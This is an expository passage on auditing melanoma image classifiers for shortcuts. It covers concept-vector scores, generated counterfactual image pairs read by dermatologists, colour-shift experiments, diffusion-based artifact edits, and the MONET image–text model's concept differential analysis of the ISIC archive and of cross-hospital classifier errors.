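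*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested TCAV on 16 classifiers with known targets, and TCAV identified the right concept for 11 of them. In some layers, its score could only be 0 or 1 because the gradient was the same for every image.

### Concepts nobody supplied

TCAV scores only the concepts that the auditor supplies. Lucieri and colleagues supplied no artifact concepts, and neither did *MelanomaNet* (2025), whose concepts are asymmetry, irregular border, multiple colours and large diameter. A network can use both pigment patterns and dark corners, so good scores for the medical criteria are not evidence against a shortcut. The trap split gave strong evidence of shortcuts in an Inception-v4, the type of network that Lucieri's team audited.

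The checklist could not fully explain a diagnosis even in a network without shortcuts. Rahman and colleagues note that 30.3% of Derm7pt images have the same seven-criterion profile as an image with a different diagnosis. A classifier needs other information to tell such lesions apart, and scores for the seven criteria don't show whether that information is medical.

Rane and colleagues' method also reports the share of a layer's variation that none of the supplied concepts explains. A large share can mean that the list of concepts is incomplete, or that the network encodes the listed concepts in a way that a linear method misses. The share does not identify which concept is missing.

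## Generated counterfactual images read by dermatologists

A counterfactual image is a generated variant of an image, altered as little as possible to change the classifier's output. An auditor can generate one version of a photograph that the classifier labels benign and another that it labels malignant, and a dermatologist can then compare the two and describe any differences. This can reveal features that nobody had suspected, whereas concept vectors require the auditor to think of a feature before testing it.

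DeGrave and colleagues based their audit of five classifiers on this idea. They posted a preprint in May 2023, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version online that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). DeGrave's dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives the most detailed account. In it, DeGrave also retreats from some of the preprint's conclusions about skin tone.

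### The classifiers and the images

| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | rebuilt version of a research classifier that became known for "dermatologist-level" performance | clinical and dermoscopic |
| ModelDerm 2018 | research; a later version has European approval | clinical only |
| Scanoma | smartphone app | not published |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | smartphone app | not published |
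| Challenge classifier | modelled on the winner of the 2020 ISIC challenge | dermoscopic only |

The method needs a classifier's gradients, so the researchers needed access to the networks themselves. Developers of some other well-known systems declined to share theirs. For the two apps, the team unpacked the Android installation files and rebuilt the networks they found inside. Across 1,000 test images, the rebuilt networks' outputs had a correlation with the originals' of 0.99 for Scanoma and 0.96 for ModelDerm.

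Two of the five classifiers are less exact copies. The SSCD network matched the app's perfectly, but the team replaced the step that resizes the user's picture, so the audit covers the network more than the app. The 2020 winner combined 90 networks and ran each on eight flipped or rotated copies of a picture, for 720 evaluations per prediction. The team instead retrained three networks of the same main type, which had an AUC of 0.966 in cross-validation, against 0.985 for the winner.

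The team's test images of melanomas and their lookalikes came from ISIC 2019 (20,260 images, 13,072 of them with diagnoses confirmed by pathologists), Fitzpatrick17k (889) and DDI (282). DDI was too small to train a generator, so the team used it only to measure performance. The findings about individual features therefore come from ISIC and Fitzpatrick17k, which some of the classifiers had trained on.

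### How the generator works

The starting point was an existing technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. It trains a generative network against one fixed classifier, as follows:

1. Divide the classifier's output range into ten bands, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1.
2. Give the generator a real image and a target band. It returns an altered image.
3. Score the altered image with the classifier. The further the score lies from the middle of the target band, the larger the penalty.
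4. Pass the altered image to a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator pays a penalty when the discriminator rates its image as unrealistic.
5. Put the altered image back through the generator with the original band as the target. Every pixel that fails to return to its original value adds to the penalty. The same penalty applies when the target is the band the image already occupies, because then the generator should change nothing.

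Training minimises

score penalty + realism penalty + 3 × reconstruction error.

In one example, Scanoma gave a lesion a score of 0.82, and the generator produced a benign version that scored 0.08 and a malignant version that scored 0.94. The two versions differed in the lesion's pigmentation and in the dots on the skin around it.

The factor of 3 controls how much the generator may change an image. The technique's inventors had suggested 100, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered it, judging by eye, until the alterations were visible but the images still resembled the originals. A higher value might have hidden some of the features the dermatologists later noted, and a lower one might have revealed more.

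The team trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of the two datasets. Training each one took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor. When they retrained a generator from scratch, the new images varied in the same key features as the old ones. For the audit, they used only the lowest and highest score bands, with target scores of 0.05 and 0.95.

### Stopping the generator from changing irrelevant features

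The original technique can add features that the classifier ignores, which could mislead an auditor. Its discriminator compares each generated image with real images that the classifier scored in the same band. If high-scoring images often contain a ruler, a generated malignant image without one looks less like its comparison group, so the generator lowers its penalty by adding a ruler, even if the classifier ignores rulers. An auditor who found rulers in the malignant versions could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on them, when they only correlate with its output.

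DeGrave and colleagues removed the score band from the discriminator, which now compares generated images with real images of every kind. Adding a ruler no longer makes a malignant version more realistic than a benign one, so it helps the generator only if it changes the classifier's score.

To test the new discriminator, they trained a classifier on ISIC images without any added marks, so it was very unlikely to have learned to use a red dot. They then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image, and no others, in the generators' training set. The generator with the old discriminator altered the dot, while the one with the new discriminator left it unchanged.

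This test supports the claim that every difference within a pair matters to the classifier, but it covers only one conspicuous mark. The training formula also doesn't directly penalise differences between the original and altered images, only changes that the generator can't reverse. A harmless, reversible change would therefore be penalised little, so the claim also depends on such a change bringing no benefit. The dermatologists compared the benign and malignant versions with each other rather than with the original photograph, so any quirk that the generator adds to both versions cancels out.

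### Screening and the blinded reading

The classifier had to score the two versions in each pair on opposite sides of its decision threshold, and two dermatologists each had to find no visible flaw, such as the droplet-shaped blobs that this kind of generator sometimes leaves. The team kept a photograph only if its pairs for all five classifiers passed both checks, which left 100 ISIC photographs and 92 from Fitzpatrick17k, or 960 pairs in total.

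Because of this rule, differences between classifiers can't come from different sets of lesions. The rule also restricts the results to photographs that all five generators could alter convincingly, which may exclude unusual ones.

The same two dermatologists, who were also co-authors, then read the pairs. The team shuffled the pairs from all five classifiers together and randomised which version appeared on the left, so the readers did not know which classifier they were judging or which image it had scored higher. For each pair, the readers chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, then listed every feature that differed and the direction of each difference.

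For the first 100 pairs, each reader described the differences in free text, and the team grouped these descriptions under common headings. For example, "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" both became prominence of skin grooves. For the remaining pairs, readers could pick from these headings and type in anything new. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take one reader around 24 hours.

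The results give a frequency and a direction for each feature. Suppose that, averaged over the two readers, hair was more prominent in the benign version of 30 pairs out of 100 and in the malignant version of 10. Because 30 is more than twice 10, hair counts as a benign feature with a frequency of 30%. If the figures were 30 and 20, its direction would count as varying by image.

How often the two dermatologists noted a feature does not measure how strongly the classifier responds to it. If a classifier is very sensitive to colour, the generator can change its score with only a faint tint, which the dermatologists may not notice. The two generally agreed on which features differed and in which direction, but not on how often.

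### Features of the lesion

The readers noted darker lesion pigmentation in most pairs, and it was the most frequent difference for every classifier on both kinds of image. The darker version was usually the malignant one, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on.

More colours in a lesion also tended to make all five classifiers more likely to predict malignancy. In dermoscopic images, the malignant counterfactuals for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD showed atypical pigment networks, and a blue-white veil was most prominent in those for the challenge classifier. Redness within the lesion made some classifiers more likely to predict malignancy and others less likely.

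These results don't depend on a list of criteria chosen in advance, so they are better evidence than Lucieri and colleagues' concept scores that classifiers use medical signs. However, a malignant version can be darker, more colourful and more irregular at once, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed to the score.

The dermatologists and the classifiers usually agreed about which version looked more like a melanoma. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. ModelDerm's kappa was negative on dermoscopic images. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both datasets, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

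### Features outside the lesion

The classifiers varied much more in their response to the surrounding skin. Of the ten differences that the readers noted most often for each classifier, the table lists those that concern the skin around the lesion or the whole picture, most frequent first.

| Classifier | Dermoscopic images (ISIC) | Clinical images (Fitzpatrick17k) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | pink tint, fine visible blood vessels, brown spots, redness | darker skin, hair, brown spots, redness |
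| ModelDerm | skin grooves, hair, pink tint | redness, pink or red tint, darker skin |
| Scanoma | skin grooves, pink tint, net-like skin texture, fine blood vessels, brown spots | redness, brown spots, darker skin, fine blood vessels |
| SSCD | blur, pink tint, brown spots | darker skin, redness, brown spots, hair, pink or red tint |
| Challenge classifier | pink tint, redness, hair, darker skin | darker skin, darker picture, redness, cooler colours, fine blood vessels |

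A pink tint was on the list for all five classifiers on dermoscopic images, and was most frequent for the challenge classifier, in 42% of pairs. The tint often covered the whole image evenly, as a change in lighting or camera settings would, whereas redness appears in patches.

In dermoscopic images, the benign versions usually had more hair than the malignant ones, which matches the slight excess of hair among benign images in ISIC 2019. The match may be a coincidence for ModelDerm, which was not trained on dermoscopic images. Even so, the generator removed some of the hair around a melanoma ModelDerm had missed when it produced the malignant version. In clinical images, the malignant versions could have more hair instead.

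Skin texture was more prominent in the benign versions for Scanoma and ModelDerm, and rarely differed between versions for the other classifiers. Brown spots were associated with malignant predictions for some classifiers and benign predictions for others.

Some of these features may be medically useful. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, which is a risk factor for melanoma. DeGrave and colleagues cite a study that found more sun damage around melanomas than around moles. If that holds, the classifiers that treated brown spots as a sign of a benign lesion were using a relevant feature in the wrong direction. Hair and skin grooves may indicate where on the body a lesion is, and grooves also vary with age. By contrast, DeGrave and colleagues attribute the pink tint to differences in how clinics took or processed their pictures, and they call reliance on lighting or colour balance almost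 certainly undesirable.

The same image pairs can suggest why a classifier made a particular mistake. Scanoma wrongly classified one benign lesion as malignant, and the comparison suggested that the lesion's dark pigmentation and atypical network were the cause. The dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied that lesion too. In another of Scanoma's false positives, the benign version had a lighter lesion and more texture in the surrounding skin, but dermatologists would not treat that texture as a sign that a lesion is benign.

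### Shifting the colour of every ISIC image

The generator alters several features together, so DeGrave and colleagues wanted to change one by itself. They chose colour, which software can alter precisely.

They converted each of the 20,260 ISIC images to CIELUV, a colour system that separates lightness from hue and colourfulness, shifted the colour by a fixed amount, and converted the image back. They repeated this for different directions around the hue circle, producing versions tinted pink, yellow, green, blue and the colours between. They chose the size of the shift by eye so that the tint was visible but still plausible. They then averaged the change in each classifier's output for each tint.

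The results matched what the dermatologists had seen in the generated images. Making an image pinker lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's. The largest average change for any tint was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other methods of shifting colour supported the same conclusions, with largest changes of 0.13 and 0.18.

The colour-shift result is the strongest in the audit because it isolates one feature and covers the whole ISIC set, not just the 100 photographs that passed the screening. The shift tints the lesion along with the skin, so the result shows that the classifiers respond to the picture's colour balance. A clinic could cause a similar shift by changing a lamp or a camera's white balance. The average changes in score don't show how many diagnoses would flip, which would matter most to a clinic.

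No other feature was successfully tested this way. DeGrave and colleagues say that existing tools can't reliably add or remove features such as an atypical pigment network without altering the rest of the picture. The evidence on lesion pigmentation, brown spots, skin texture, redness and hair therefore comes only from the generated pairs. Hair seems the easiest of these to test, because researchers could paste it into photographs as others have pasted rulers and dark frames.

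The team did not try to correct any of the classifiers.

### Dark skin or a dark photograph

Darker skin around the lesion was the second most frequent difference in the clinical images, and it always appeared in the malignant version. The effect was most prominent for the challenge classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. If the darkening reflects skin tone, people with darker skin could receive more false alarms.

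The generated images do not settle whether the classifier relies on skin tone. In some pairs, only the rim of the lesion darkened, which in effect enlarged the lesion. In others, the change affected areas already in shadow. In still others, the skin darkened evenly, as it would with a darker skin tone, a dimmer lamp or a shorter exposure.

The preprint from DeGrave and colleagues presented this as a mechanism behind the poorer performance on dark skin that Daneshjou and colleagues had found. The dissertation says only that several routes to unequal performance are possible. Between the preprint and the dissertation, the team tested brightness directly by altering the Fitzpatrick17k images in three ways: multiplying the light in each pixel, adding a constant to the lightness, and multiplying the lightness in a newer colour system. The three methods gave considerably different results for how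 the classifiers respond.

One reason may be contrast. If the skin has a lightness of 70 out of 100 and the lesion 30, halving the light in every pixel takes them to about 52 and 20, which shrinks the gap from 40 to 32. Subtracting 15 from both original lightness values leaves the gap at 40. A classifier that responds to the contrast between lesion and skin would react to the first change and not the second, though both darken the photograph.

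A classifier could perform worse on dark skin even if it does not respond to skin tone itself. Camera makers have tended to tune exposure and colour for light skin, so photographs of dark skin may differ systematically in brightness and tint. A flash can also leave reflections on dark skin, and the dermatologists occasionally noted reflections as a difference between the two versions of an image. To tell whether a classifier responds to skin tone or to these photographic differences, an auditor would need a measure of the patient's skin tone that does not change with the lighting.

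### What the generator tends to miss

Counterfactual images suit features that spread over the whole picture because they can show how a change, such as making the pixels pinker, affects the classifier's output. Attribution maps show only which pixels matter. The team had first tried three kinds of attribution map and learned little except that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion.

The method is weaker at detecting reliance on objects. None of the lists of ten leading differences includes rulers, ink or dark corners, although Wegley and colleagues found dark corners in more than a third of the ISIC 2019 images. The networks might have ignored these features. But the generator's design resembles that of CycleGAN, an image-translation network that handles large changes of shape poorly, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that their generator may rarely change the size of a lesion. The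 same weakness could keep it from adding or removing a ruler. Cropping may also have contributed, because the team cut each picture to a central square, which removes a quarter of the width of a HAM10000 image and anything at its sides.

The audit also provides little information about sutures and coloured patches, because they rarely appear in the photographs. A classifier could fail badly on a melanoma with a patch beside it, as the network of Nauta and colleagues did, and still produce a reassuring set of counterfactual pairs.

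The readers can also report only what they can see and put into words. Networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find hard to do, so a skin-lesion classifier might use patterns that no dermatologist would recognise. The tally of features also doesn't show whether two of them act together, for example whether a pink tint matters only when the lesion is pale.

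### Adding artifacts with a diffusion model

For ink, rulers and patches, adding the artifact to the image is more direct. Researchers increasingly do this with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. These models now dominate high-quality medical image synthesis, according to *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025).

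Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, used a diffusion model to add one artifact at a time to an image. Each original and its altered copy form a controlled pair, so a difference in score is the effect of the edit, as in the Heidelberg photographs with and without ink. They worked with the ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2 collections.

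Classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artifacts, which is consistent with the earlier experiments in which researchers added those three by hand or by pasting. But a classifier can be sensitive to an artifact without using it as a shortcut.

Jin and Ghassemi also used bounding boxes to separate the lesion from its background, and found that networks trained on whole images outperformed those trained on the lesion alone or the background alone. The background therefore helps with diagnosis, at least within these collections, which fits the erasure experiments from Campinas.

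They then filtered the images by spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad areas of colour and shade, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as thin lines. The low frequencies were essential for predicting melanoma, which is consistent with the dominant role of lesion pigmentation in the DeGrave audit. But overall tint and brightness are also low-frequency features, so the filter cannot separate a melanoma's colour from the effect of lighting.

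A generated pair is a fair test only if the feature being tested is all that changes between the two images. Sun, Jiang and colleagues observe in *Context-Preserving Dermoscopic Editing* that general-purpose editing methods often alter the whole image or the tissue around the lesion, which risks changing diagnostic cues. Their diffusion model confines its edits with a mask. *OASIS* (2026) avoids the problem by placing hair, rulers or dark frames in a synthetic skin scene before simulating the photograph, and users can adjust each one. However, the simulated images may look less like real photographs than edited photographs do.

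### Changing one diagnostic criterion at a time

Diffusion models can also vary the medical signs that DeGrave and colleagues could not edit. Rahman and colleagues trained one on ISIC 2020 images at 128 × 128 pixels, with a separate control for each of the seven checklist criteria. They raised one control from 0 to 1 while holding the other six, the starting noise and the target colour fixed, and recorded the change in a classifier's score.

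Between 78.5% and 84.8% of the first generated test images fell outside the colour range of 99% of real ones. This happened because each image starts as random noise, and the noise's average colour largely determined that of the finished image. After the team adjusted the noise to match real colours, the share fell to between 6.6% and 13.3%. DeGrave's five classifiers responded strongly to tint, so an audit with the uncorrected images could have mistakenly measured their response to colour balance.

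The controls were not independent either. Only four of the seven (pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression) raised their own criterion more than any other control did. Even the pigmentation control, which represents irregular blotches of pigment, raised the blue-white veil more than it raised pigmentation, according to a second network's scores. A classifier's response to that control may therefore be partly a response to the veil.

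With that qualification, turning up the pigmentation control raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and all six trained on HAM10000. The average rise in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a score p, was 3.12 for the ISIC classifiers and 4.01 for the HAM10000 classifiers. A rise of 3.12 multiplies the odds by about 23, which would take a score of 0.10 to 0.72.

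For comparison, the team ran the same sweep on 18 classifiers trained with shuffled diagnoses, which could not have learned anything about melanoma. After adjustment for differences in score scale, the classifiers trained on the correct diagnoses responded about four times as strongly. The regression control also raised the scores of the ISIC 2020 classifiers, but not those of the classifiers trained on HAM10000. The team also tested its method on classifiers with known targets, with mixed success.

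The pigmentation result supports the DeGrave finding, using a different generator, different classifiers and no human readers. In both audits, the pigment changes that shifted the score came with other changes, so neither audit completely isolates the effect of pigmentation.

Some diffusion models can also classify images. The model in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (2025) reconstructs an image under each possible diagnosis and chooses the diagnosis with the smallest error, so it can produce a counterfactual without a separate generator. In one example, it changed the colour and intensity of a melanoma image to turn it into a healthy one. Such a counterfactual can be used to explain only the model that made it, and an auditor would still need a test like the colour shift to tell whether the important change was in the lesion's pigment or in the colour of the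 whole photograph.

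## Concept scores from a dermatology image–text model

In the DeGrave audit, two dermatologists had to describe the differences between the images. Some of the same researchers also built MONET ("medical concept retriever"), a network that attaches descriptions automatically. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues trained it on pictures and captions from medical publications (*Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature*, 2024). Given a photograph and a phrase such as "purple pen", MONET computes how well the two match. An auditor can use it to score tens of thousands of images for ink, hair or redness without labelling any by hand.

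### Learning to match pictures with captions

MONET is built on CLIP, a general-purpose OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

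The training is called contrastive because the networks learn by telling right pairings from wrong ones. A batch of three pictures and their three captions has nine possible pairings, of which three are right. Suppose one picture has scaled similarities of 2 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with the other two. Raising e to each number and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the first probability, about 0.41, and it shrinks as the similarity with the right caption rises relative to the others. The same calculation is done for each caption against the three pictures. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, so each picture's own caption was compared with 32,767 others.

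CLIP has no fixed list of categories. To classify a photograph, a user compares its embedding with those of several phrases and picks the closest phrase. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories. On ImageNet, a standard test of everyday images, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

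Kim, Gadgil and colleagues started from CLIP's weights and continued training on dermatology data. They downloaded 496,510 articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, and extracted about 3.2 million figures, most of which were graphs, diagrams or X-rays. They grouped the figures by appearance and discarded groups that did not show skin, repeating this three times until 50,265 pictures remained. Another 55,285 came from 55 medical textbooks, for a total of 105,550. Training took an hour and 40 minutes on six graphics processors.

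Medical captions describe diseases far more often than they mention a ruler or a sticker. MONET may therefore have learned to recognise such objects as much from CLIP's original training as from the dermatology texts.

### From a phrase to a score

To score a dermoscopic image for purple ink, MONET compares it with two pieces of text. One is a sentence containing the concept, such as "This is dermoscopy of purple pen", and the other is the same sentence with the concept left out. If the image's similarities to the two are s and r, the concept presence score is

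e^(s/λ) / (e^(s/λ) + e^(r/λ)),

where λ is a scaling constant learned in training. With λ = 0.01, an image with s = 0.26 and r = 0.24 scores 0.88. If s were 0.23, the score would be 0.27. A score of 0.5 means that naming the concept makes the sentence match the picture neither better nor worse. MONET averages over several sentence templates, and over several terms where a concept has synonyms.

The score applies to the whole picture and doesn't show where a concept appears. A high score for "blue" could come from a blue-white veil inside the lesion, from ink beside it, or from the camera's colour balance. MONET also receives only the central square of each picture, reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. As in the DeGrave audit, this crop can cut off a ruler at the side.

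### How accurate the scores are

SkinCon, the set of clinical images that dermatologists labelled for 48 concepts, provided the main test. The team used 1,645 images and the 21 concepts with at least 30 positive examples. They compared MONET with plain CLIP and with a ResNet-50 trained directly on the SkinCon labels. The preprint of the study gives these results:

| Model | Mean AUC over 21 concepts | Concepts with an AUC above 0.7 |
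|---|---|---|
| MONET | 0.766 | 19 |
| CLIP | 0.692 | 9 |
| ResNet-50 trained on the labels | 0.692 | 11 |

The preprint concluded that MONET outperformed supervised models, which are trained on labels. The published version makes a weaker claim. suinleelab's *MONET*, the team's code repository, describes the model as annotating concepts "competitively with supervised models", and *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems*, from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, calls it comparable to models built on small labelled datasets. After the team set aside images for testing and validation, the supervised ResNet-50 had only about 1,050 to train on. It is fair to conclude that MONET roughly matches what a developer could get from a thousand expert-labelled images, without needing any.

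The comparison with CLIP is more reliable because neither model trained on the SkinCon labels. It shows that the dermatology captions helped with medical terms, but it does not measure how well MONET finds artifacts. For those, the team published the 30 highest-scoring ISIC images each for purple pen, orange stickers, nails, hair and dark borders. Readers can use these images to check the top of each ranking, but not to find out how many inked images rank lower.

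A test on clinical images doesn't show how well MONET reads dermoscopic ones, which make up the ISIC archive. A later paper, *Derm1M* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared MONET with DermLIP, a rival model that the researchers trained on their new dataset of about a million image–text pairs from videos, forums, papers and textbooks. Both models had an AUC of about 0.69 on the seven checklist criteria in Derm7pt, and DermLIP led by 2.3 points on 32 SkinCon concepts. When the researchers inspected the ten highest-scoring ISIC images for each artifact, MONET struggled with subtle rulers and did worse than DermLIP on nails. The researchers have an interest in DermLIP doing better, but missed rulers are to be expected with small, cropped images.

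Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained DermFM-Zero on over four million images and image–text pairs. They tested retrieval on dermoscopic images by measuring what share of the 50 top-ranked images for a feature actually had it. For streaks, the share was 0.64 with DermFM-Zero, 0.58 with MONET and 0.22 with CLIP. For the pigment network, it was 0.94, 0.80 and 0.52. MONET is thus no longer the most accurate tool of its kind, though it remains far better than CLIP on these structures.

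### Comparing two sets of images

The simplest audit with MONET involves no classifier at all. The team calls it concept differential analysis, and it compares any two sets of images:

1. Average the embeddings of the images in each set, after scaling every embedding to the same length.
2. Subtract one average from the other.
3. Multiply the difference by the embedding of each concept phrase, number by number, and add up the products.

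A positive result means the concept is more present in the first set. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the averages were (0.7, 0.2) for malignant images and (0.6, 0.5) for benign ones. Subtracting the benign average from the malignant one gives (0.1, −0.3). A phrase with the embedding (1, 0) scores 0.1, so its concept is more present in the malignant images. A phrase with the embedding (0, 1) scores −0.3, so its concept is more present in the benign images.

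The score is the phrase's average similarity to the first set of images minus its average similarity to the second. A few images with an obvious sticker can therefore produce the same score as a faint tint across thousands. The method ranks concepts with little effort, but someone still has to look at the images to learn what produced a high score.

The team applied it to 71,242 ISIC images, 10,091 of them malignant, with 56 concepts. These were the 48 from SkinCon and eight more: redness, pinkness, purple ink, nails, hair, orange stickers, gel and the dark border left by a dermatoscope. The concepts that leaned furthest each way were:

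- towards malignant: ulcer, erosion, warty, pinkish and blue;
- towards benign: orange sticker, hypopigmentation (pale skin), salmon colour, xerosis (dry skin) and hyperpigmentation (dark skin patches).

Ulcers and erosions make medical sense, because skin cancers often break down the surface. The orange sticker result confirms the link between coloured patches and benign lesions that Nauta and colleagues had found. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues found it without patch labels, although they had to put "orange sticker" on the list of concepts themselves. Rulers were not on the list, so this audit could not have found their link with melanoma, which appears in every hand count of the archive.

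The hyperpigmentation result is more puzzling, since darker lesions pushed most of DeGrave's classifiers towards predicting malignancy. The two results need not conflict, because the hyperpigmentation result describes a dataset rather than classifiers. Most benign ISIC lesions are pigmented moles, whereas many malignant ones are carcinomas with little pigment, and a phrase about dark patches may match moles.

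### Redness in Vienna and Barcelona

Associations that reverse between hospitals are particularly dangerous, because a classifier that learns one at the first hospital will make errors by relying on it at the second. The team looked for such reversals by running the malignant–benign comparison separately on the two largest sources in the ISIC archive. The Medical University of Vienna contributed 1,824 malignant and 8,049 benign images, and the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona contributed 6,097 malignant and 6,205 benign images.

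Redness differed more between the two hospitals than any other concept. It was associated with malignancy in the Barcelona images and with benign lesions in the Vienna images. As a check, the team sorted each hospital's images by redness score and looked at the top 500 and the top 1,000, which were mostly malignant in Barcelona and mostly benign in Vienna.

This check is weaker than it appears for Vienna, where only 18% of the images are malignant, so 500 images drawn at random would also be mostly benign. In Barcelona, where the two classes are almost equal in number, a malignant majority among the reddest images is informative. The differential analysis is better evidence for Vienna because it compares the average malignant image with the average benign one, so it does not depend on how many there are of each.

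The analysis does not establish where the redness comes from. The two hospitals may see different red lesions, for instance more carcinomas in one and more harmless vascular growths in the other. They may also light and process their photographs differently. A difference in lesions would be a real medical signal that varies with the patients, while a difference in photography would be an artifact. Either would harm the performance of a classifier moved from one hospital to the other. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, a post by the developers, presents such differences between sources as the main lesson of the ISIC audit.

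### From a dataset to a classifier's errors

The same comparison can be turned on a classifier by choosing the two sets of images according to its mistakes. The team calls this procedure MA-MONET, for "model auditing with MONET":

1. Run the classifier on a test set with known diagnoses.
2. Sort the test images into clusters that look alike. The features come from a separate network trained on everyday photographs, so the clusters don't depend on the classifier under audit.
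3. Choose a decision threshold and compute the classifier's accuracy overall and in each cluster. Clusters below the overall accuracy count as weak.
4. Pair each weak cluster with the most similar cluster in which the classifier does better than average.
5. Run concept differential analysis between the two, drop concepts whose presence score in the weak cluster is below 0.5, and rank the rest.

Comparing a cluster where a classifier does poorly with a similar one where it does well narrows down the possible causes of its errors. Suppose the classifier is right on 60% of images in one cluster of small brown lesions and 90% in a neighbouring one. Lesion size and colour can't explain the gap, since both clusters share them. If images in the weaker cluster score higher for "gel", gel may be contributing to the errors.

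The procedure uses only the classifier's predictions, so, unlike the DeGrave generators, it can audit a commercial system whose network is private. It also works without training anything new for each classifier.

### A test with planted correlations

To test whether MA-MONET correctly identifies the cause of a classifier's errors, the team built classifiers with a known fault. From Fitzpatrick17k and DDI, they assembled training sets in which 500 malignant images all showed a chosen SkinCon concept and 500 benign images all lacked it. They reversed this link in the test sets. They repeated the process with 20 random selections of images for each of five concepts (crust, hyperpigmentation, plaque, erythema (redness) and papule), making 100 settings. The average AUC was 0.779 on validation images and 0.458 on the reversed test images, so the networks had evidently learned to rely on something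 whose link to malignancy was reversed in the test sets.

MA-MONET then sorted each test set into 40 clusters, about 20 of which were weak. The team ran the procedure twice on the same clusters, once with concepts from MONET and once with concepts from plain CLIP. The table gives the share of settings in which the planted concept appeared at or above a given rank.

| Position in the list | MONET | CLIP |
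|---|---|---|
| First | 59% | 27% |
| First or second | 80% | 52% |
| Among the first three | 89% | 66% |

The scoring was lenient. A setting counted as a success if an acceptable concept appeared high enough in the list for any weak cluster, and settings had two acceptable concepts on average. For example, planting "papule" among the malignant images also made "plaque" more common among the benign ones, so either counted. If 20 lists were independent random draws from 48 concepts, one of two acceptable concepts would come first in at least one list 57% of the time. Real lists are not independent, because similar clusters tend to get similar concepts. CLIP's 27% on identical clusters is therefore a better baseline, and MONET clearly beats it. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to review about 20 lists, and the test does not measure how many of the other top concepts were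 false leads.

The planted concepts were also medical terms in clinical photographs, with no artifacts among them, and the link in training was perfect. An association as faint as the one between hair and benign lesions in ISIC 2019 would be much harder to detect.

### Two classifiers that change hospital

The team next trained a classifier on the Vienna images and tested it on the Barcelona ones, then did the reverse.

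| Trained on | Tested on | AUC on held-out images from the training hospital | AUC at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Barcelona | 0.885 | 0.707 |
| Barcelona | Vienna | 0.844 | 0.741 |

For the Vienna classifier, the cluster with the most errors was associated with the concepts "blue", "black", "grey", "pigmented" and "flat-topped". Several other clusters where it performed poorly were associated with words for red. One of these, labelled "erythema", "salmon", "sclerosis", "scar" and "translucent", contained 74 malignant images, and the classifier misclassified 55 of them as benign.

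Redness ranked highest for the Barcelona classifier. Its worst cluster was associated with pinkish, erythema, grey, red and atrophy, and it called 103 of the 197 benign images in that cluster malignant. Both errors are in the direction expected from the dataset audit. A network that learned in Vienna that red lesions are harmless would miss red cancers in Barcelona, and one that learned the opposite in Barcelona would raise false alarms in Vienna.

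### Redness remains a suspect

The audit thus supports two of the three findings an audit can report. Redness correlates with the diagnosis, in opposite directions at the two hospitals, and each classifier's errors at the other hospital are associated with redness. The audit does not establish the third finding, that the classifiers rely on redness, because the team did not make any image redder or less red to see whether the classifier's output changed.

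The difference in cancer rates could also explain these errors. Half of the Barcelona images are malignant, compared with 18% in Vienna. A network trained where cancers are rare tends to give low scores, and one trained where they are common tends to give high scores. Depending on the threshold, this alone could produce missed cancers in Barcelona and false alarms in Vienna, regardless of lesion colour. The team chose the threshold that gave the best balance between catching cancers and avoiding false alarms, which may have offset some of this effect. Comparing the share of red cancers that the Vienna classifier missed with the share of other cancers it missed would help to tell the explanations apart.

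The Vienna classifier might also miss the red cancers in the Barcelona collection, which deliberately includes difficult cases, because they are of kinds it seldom saw in training. Their shape or surface could then cause the errors, and redness would only be a trait they share.

Because the team had trained both classifiers itself, it could have intervened by applying a reddish version of DeGrave's colour shift to the Barcelona images and rerunning the Vienna classifier to see whether its scores fell.

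In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) object to correlational audits of this kind in general. In their synthetic test, a method similar to MA-MONET correctly identified the direction of a misleading feature's effect in 18% of cases, compared with 92% for a method that uses the model's internals.

The published paper adds a case study that uses MONET to analyze the results of a clinical trial of an AI system. MONET suits this task because it needs no access to the system's network, and a trial records the images, diagnoses and system's answers. Recorded answers can link errors to a concept but cannot establish that the system relies on it.

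### A classifier built from concept scores

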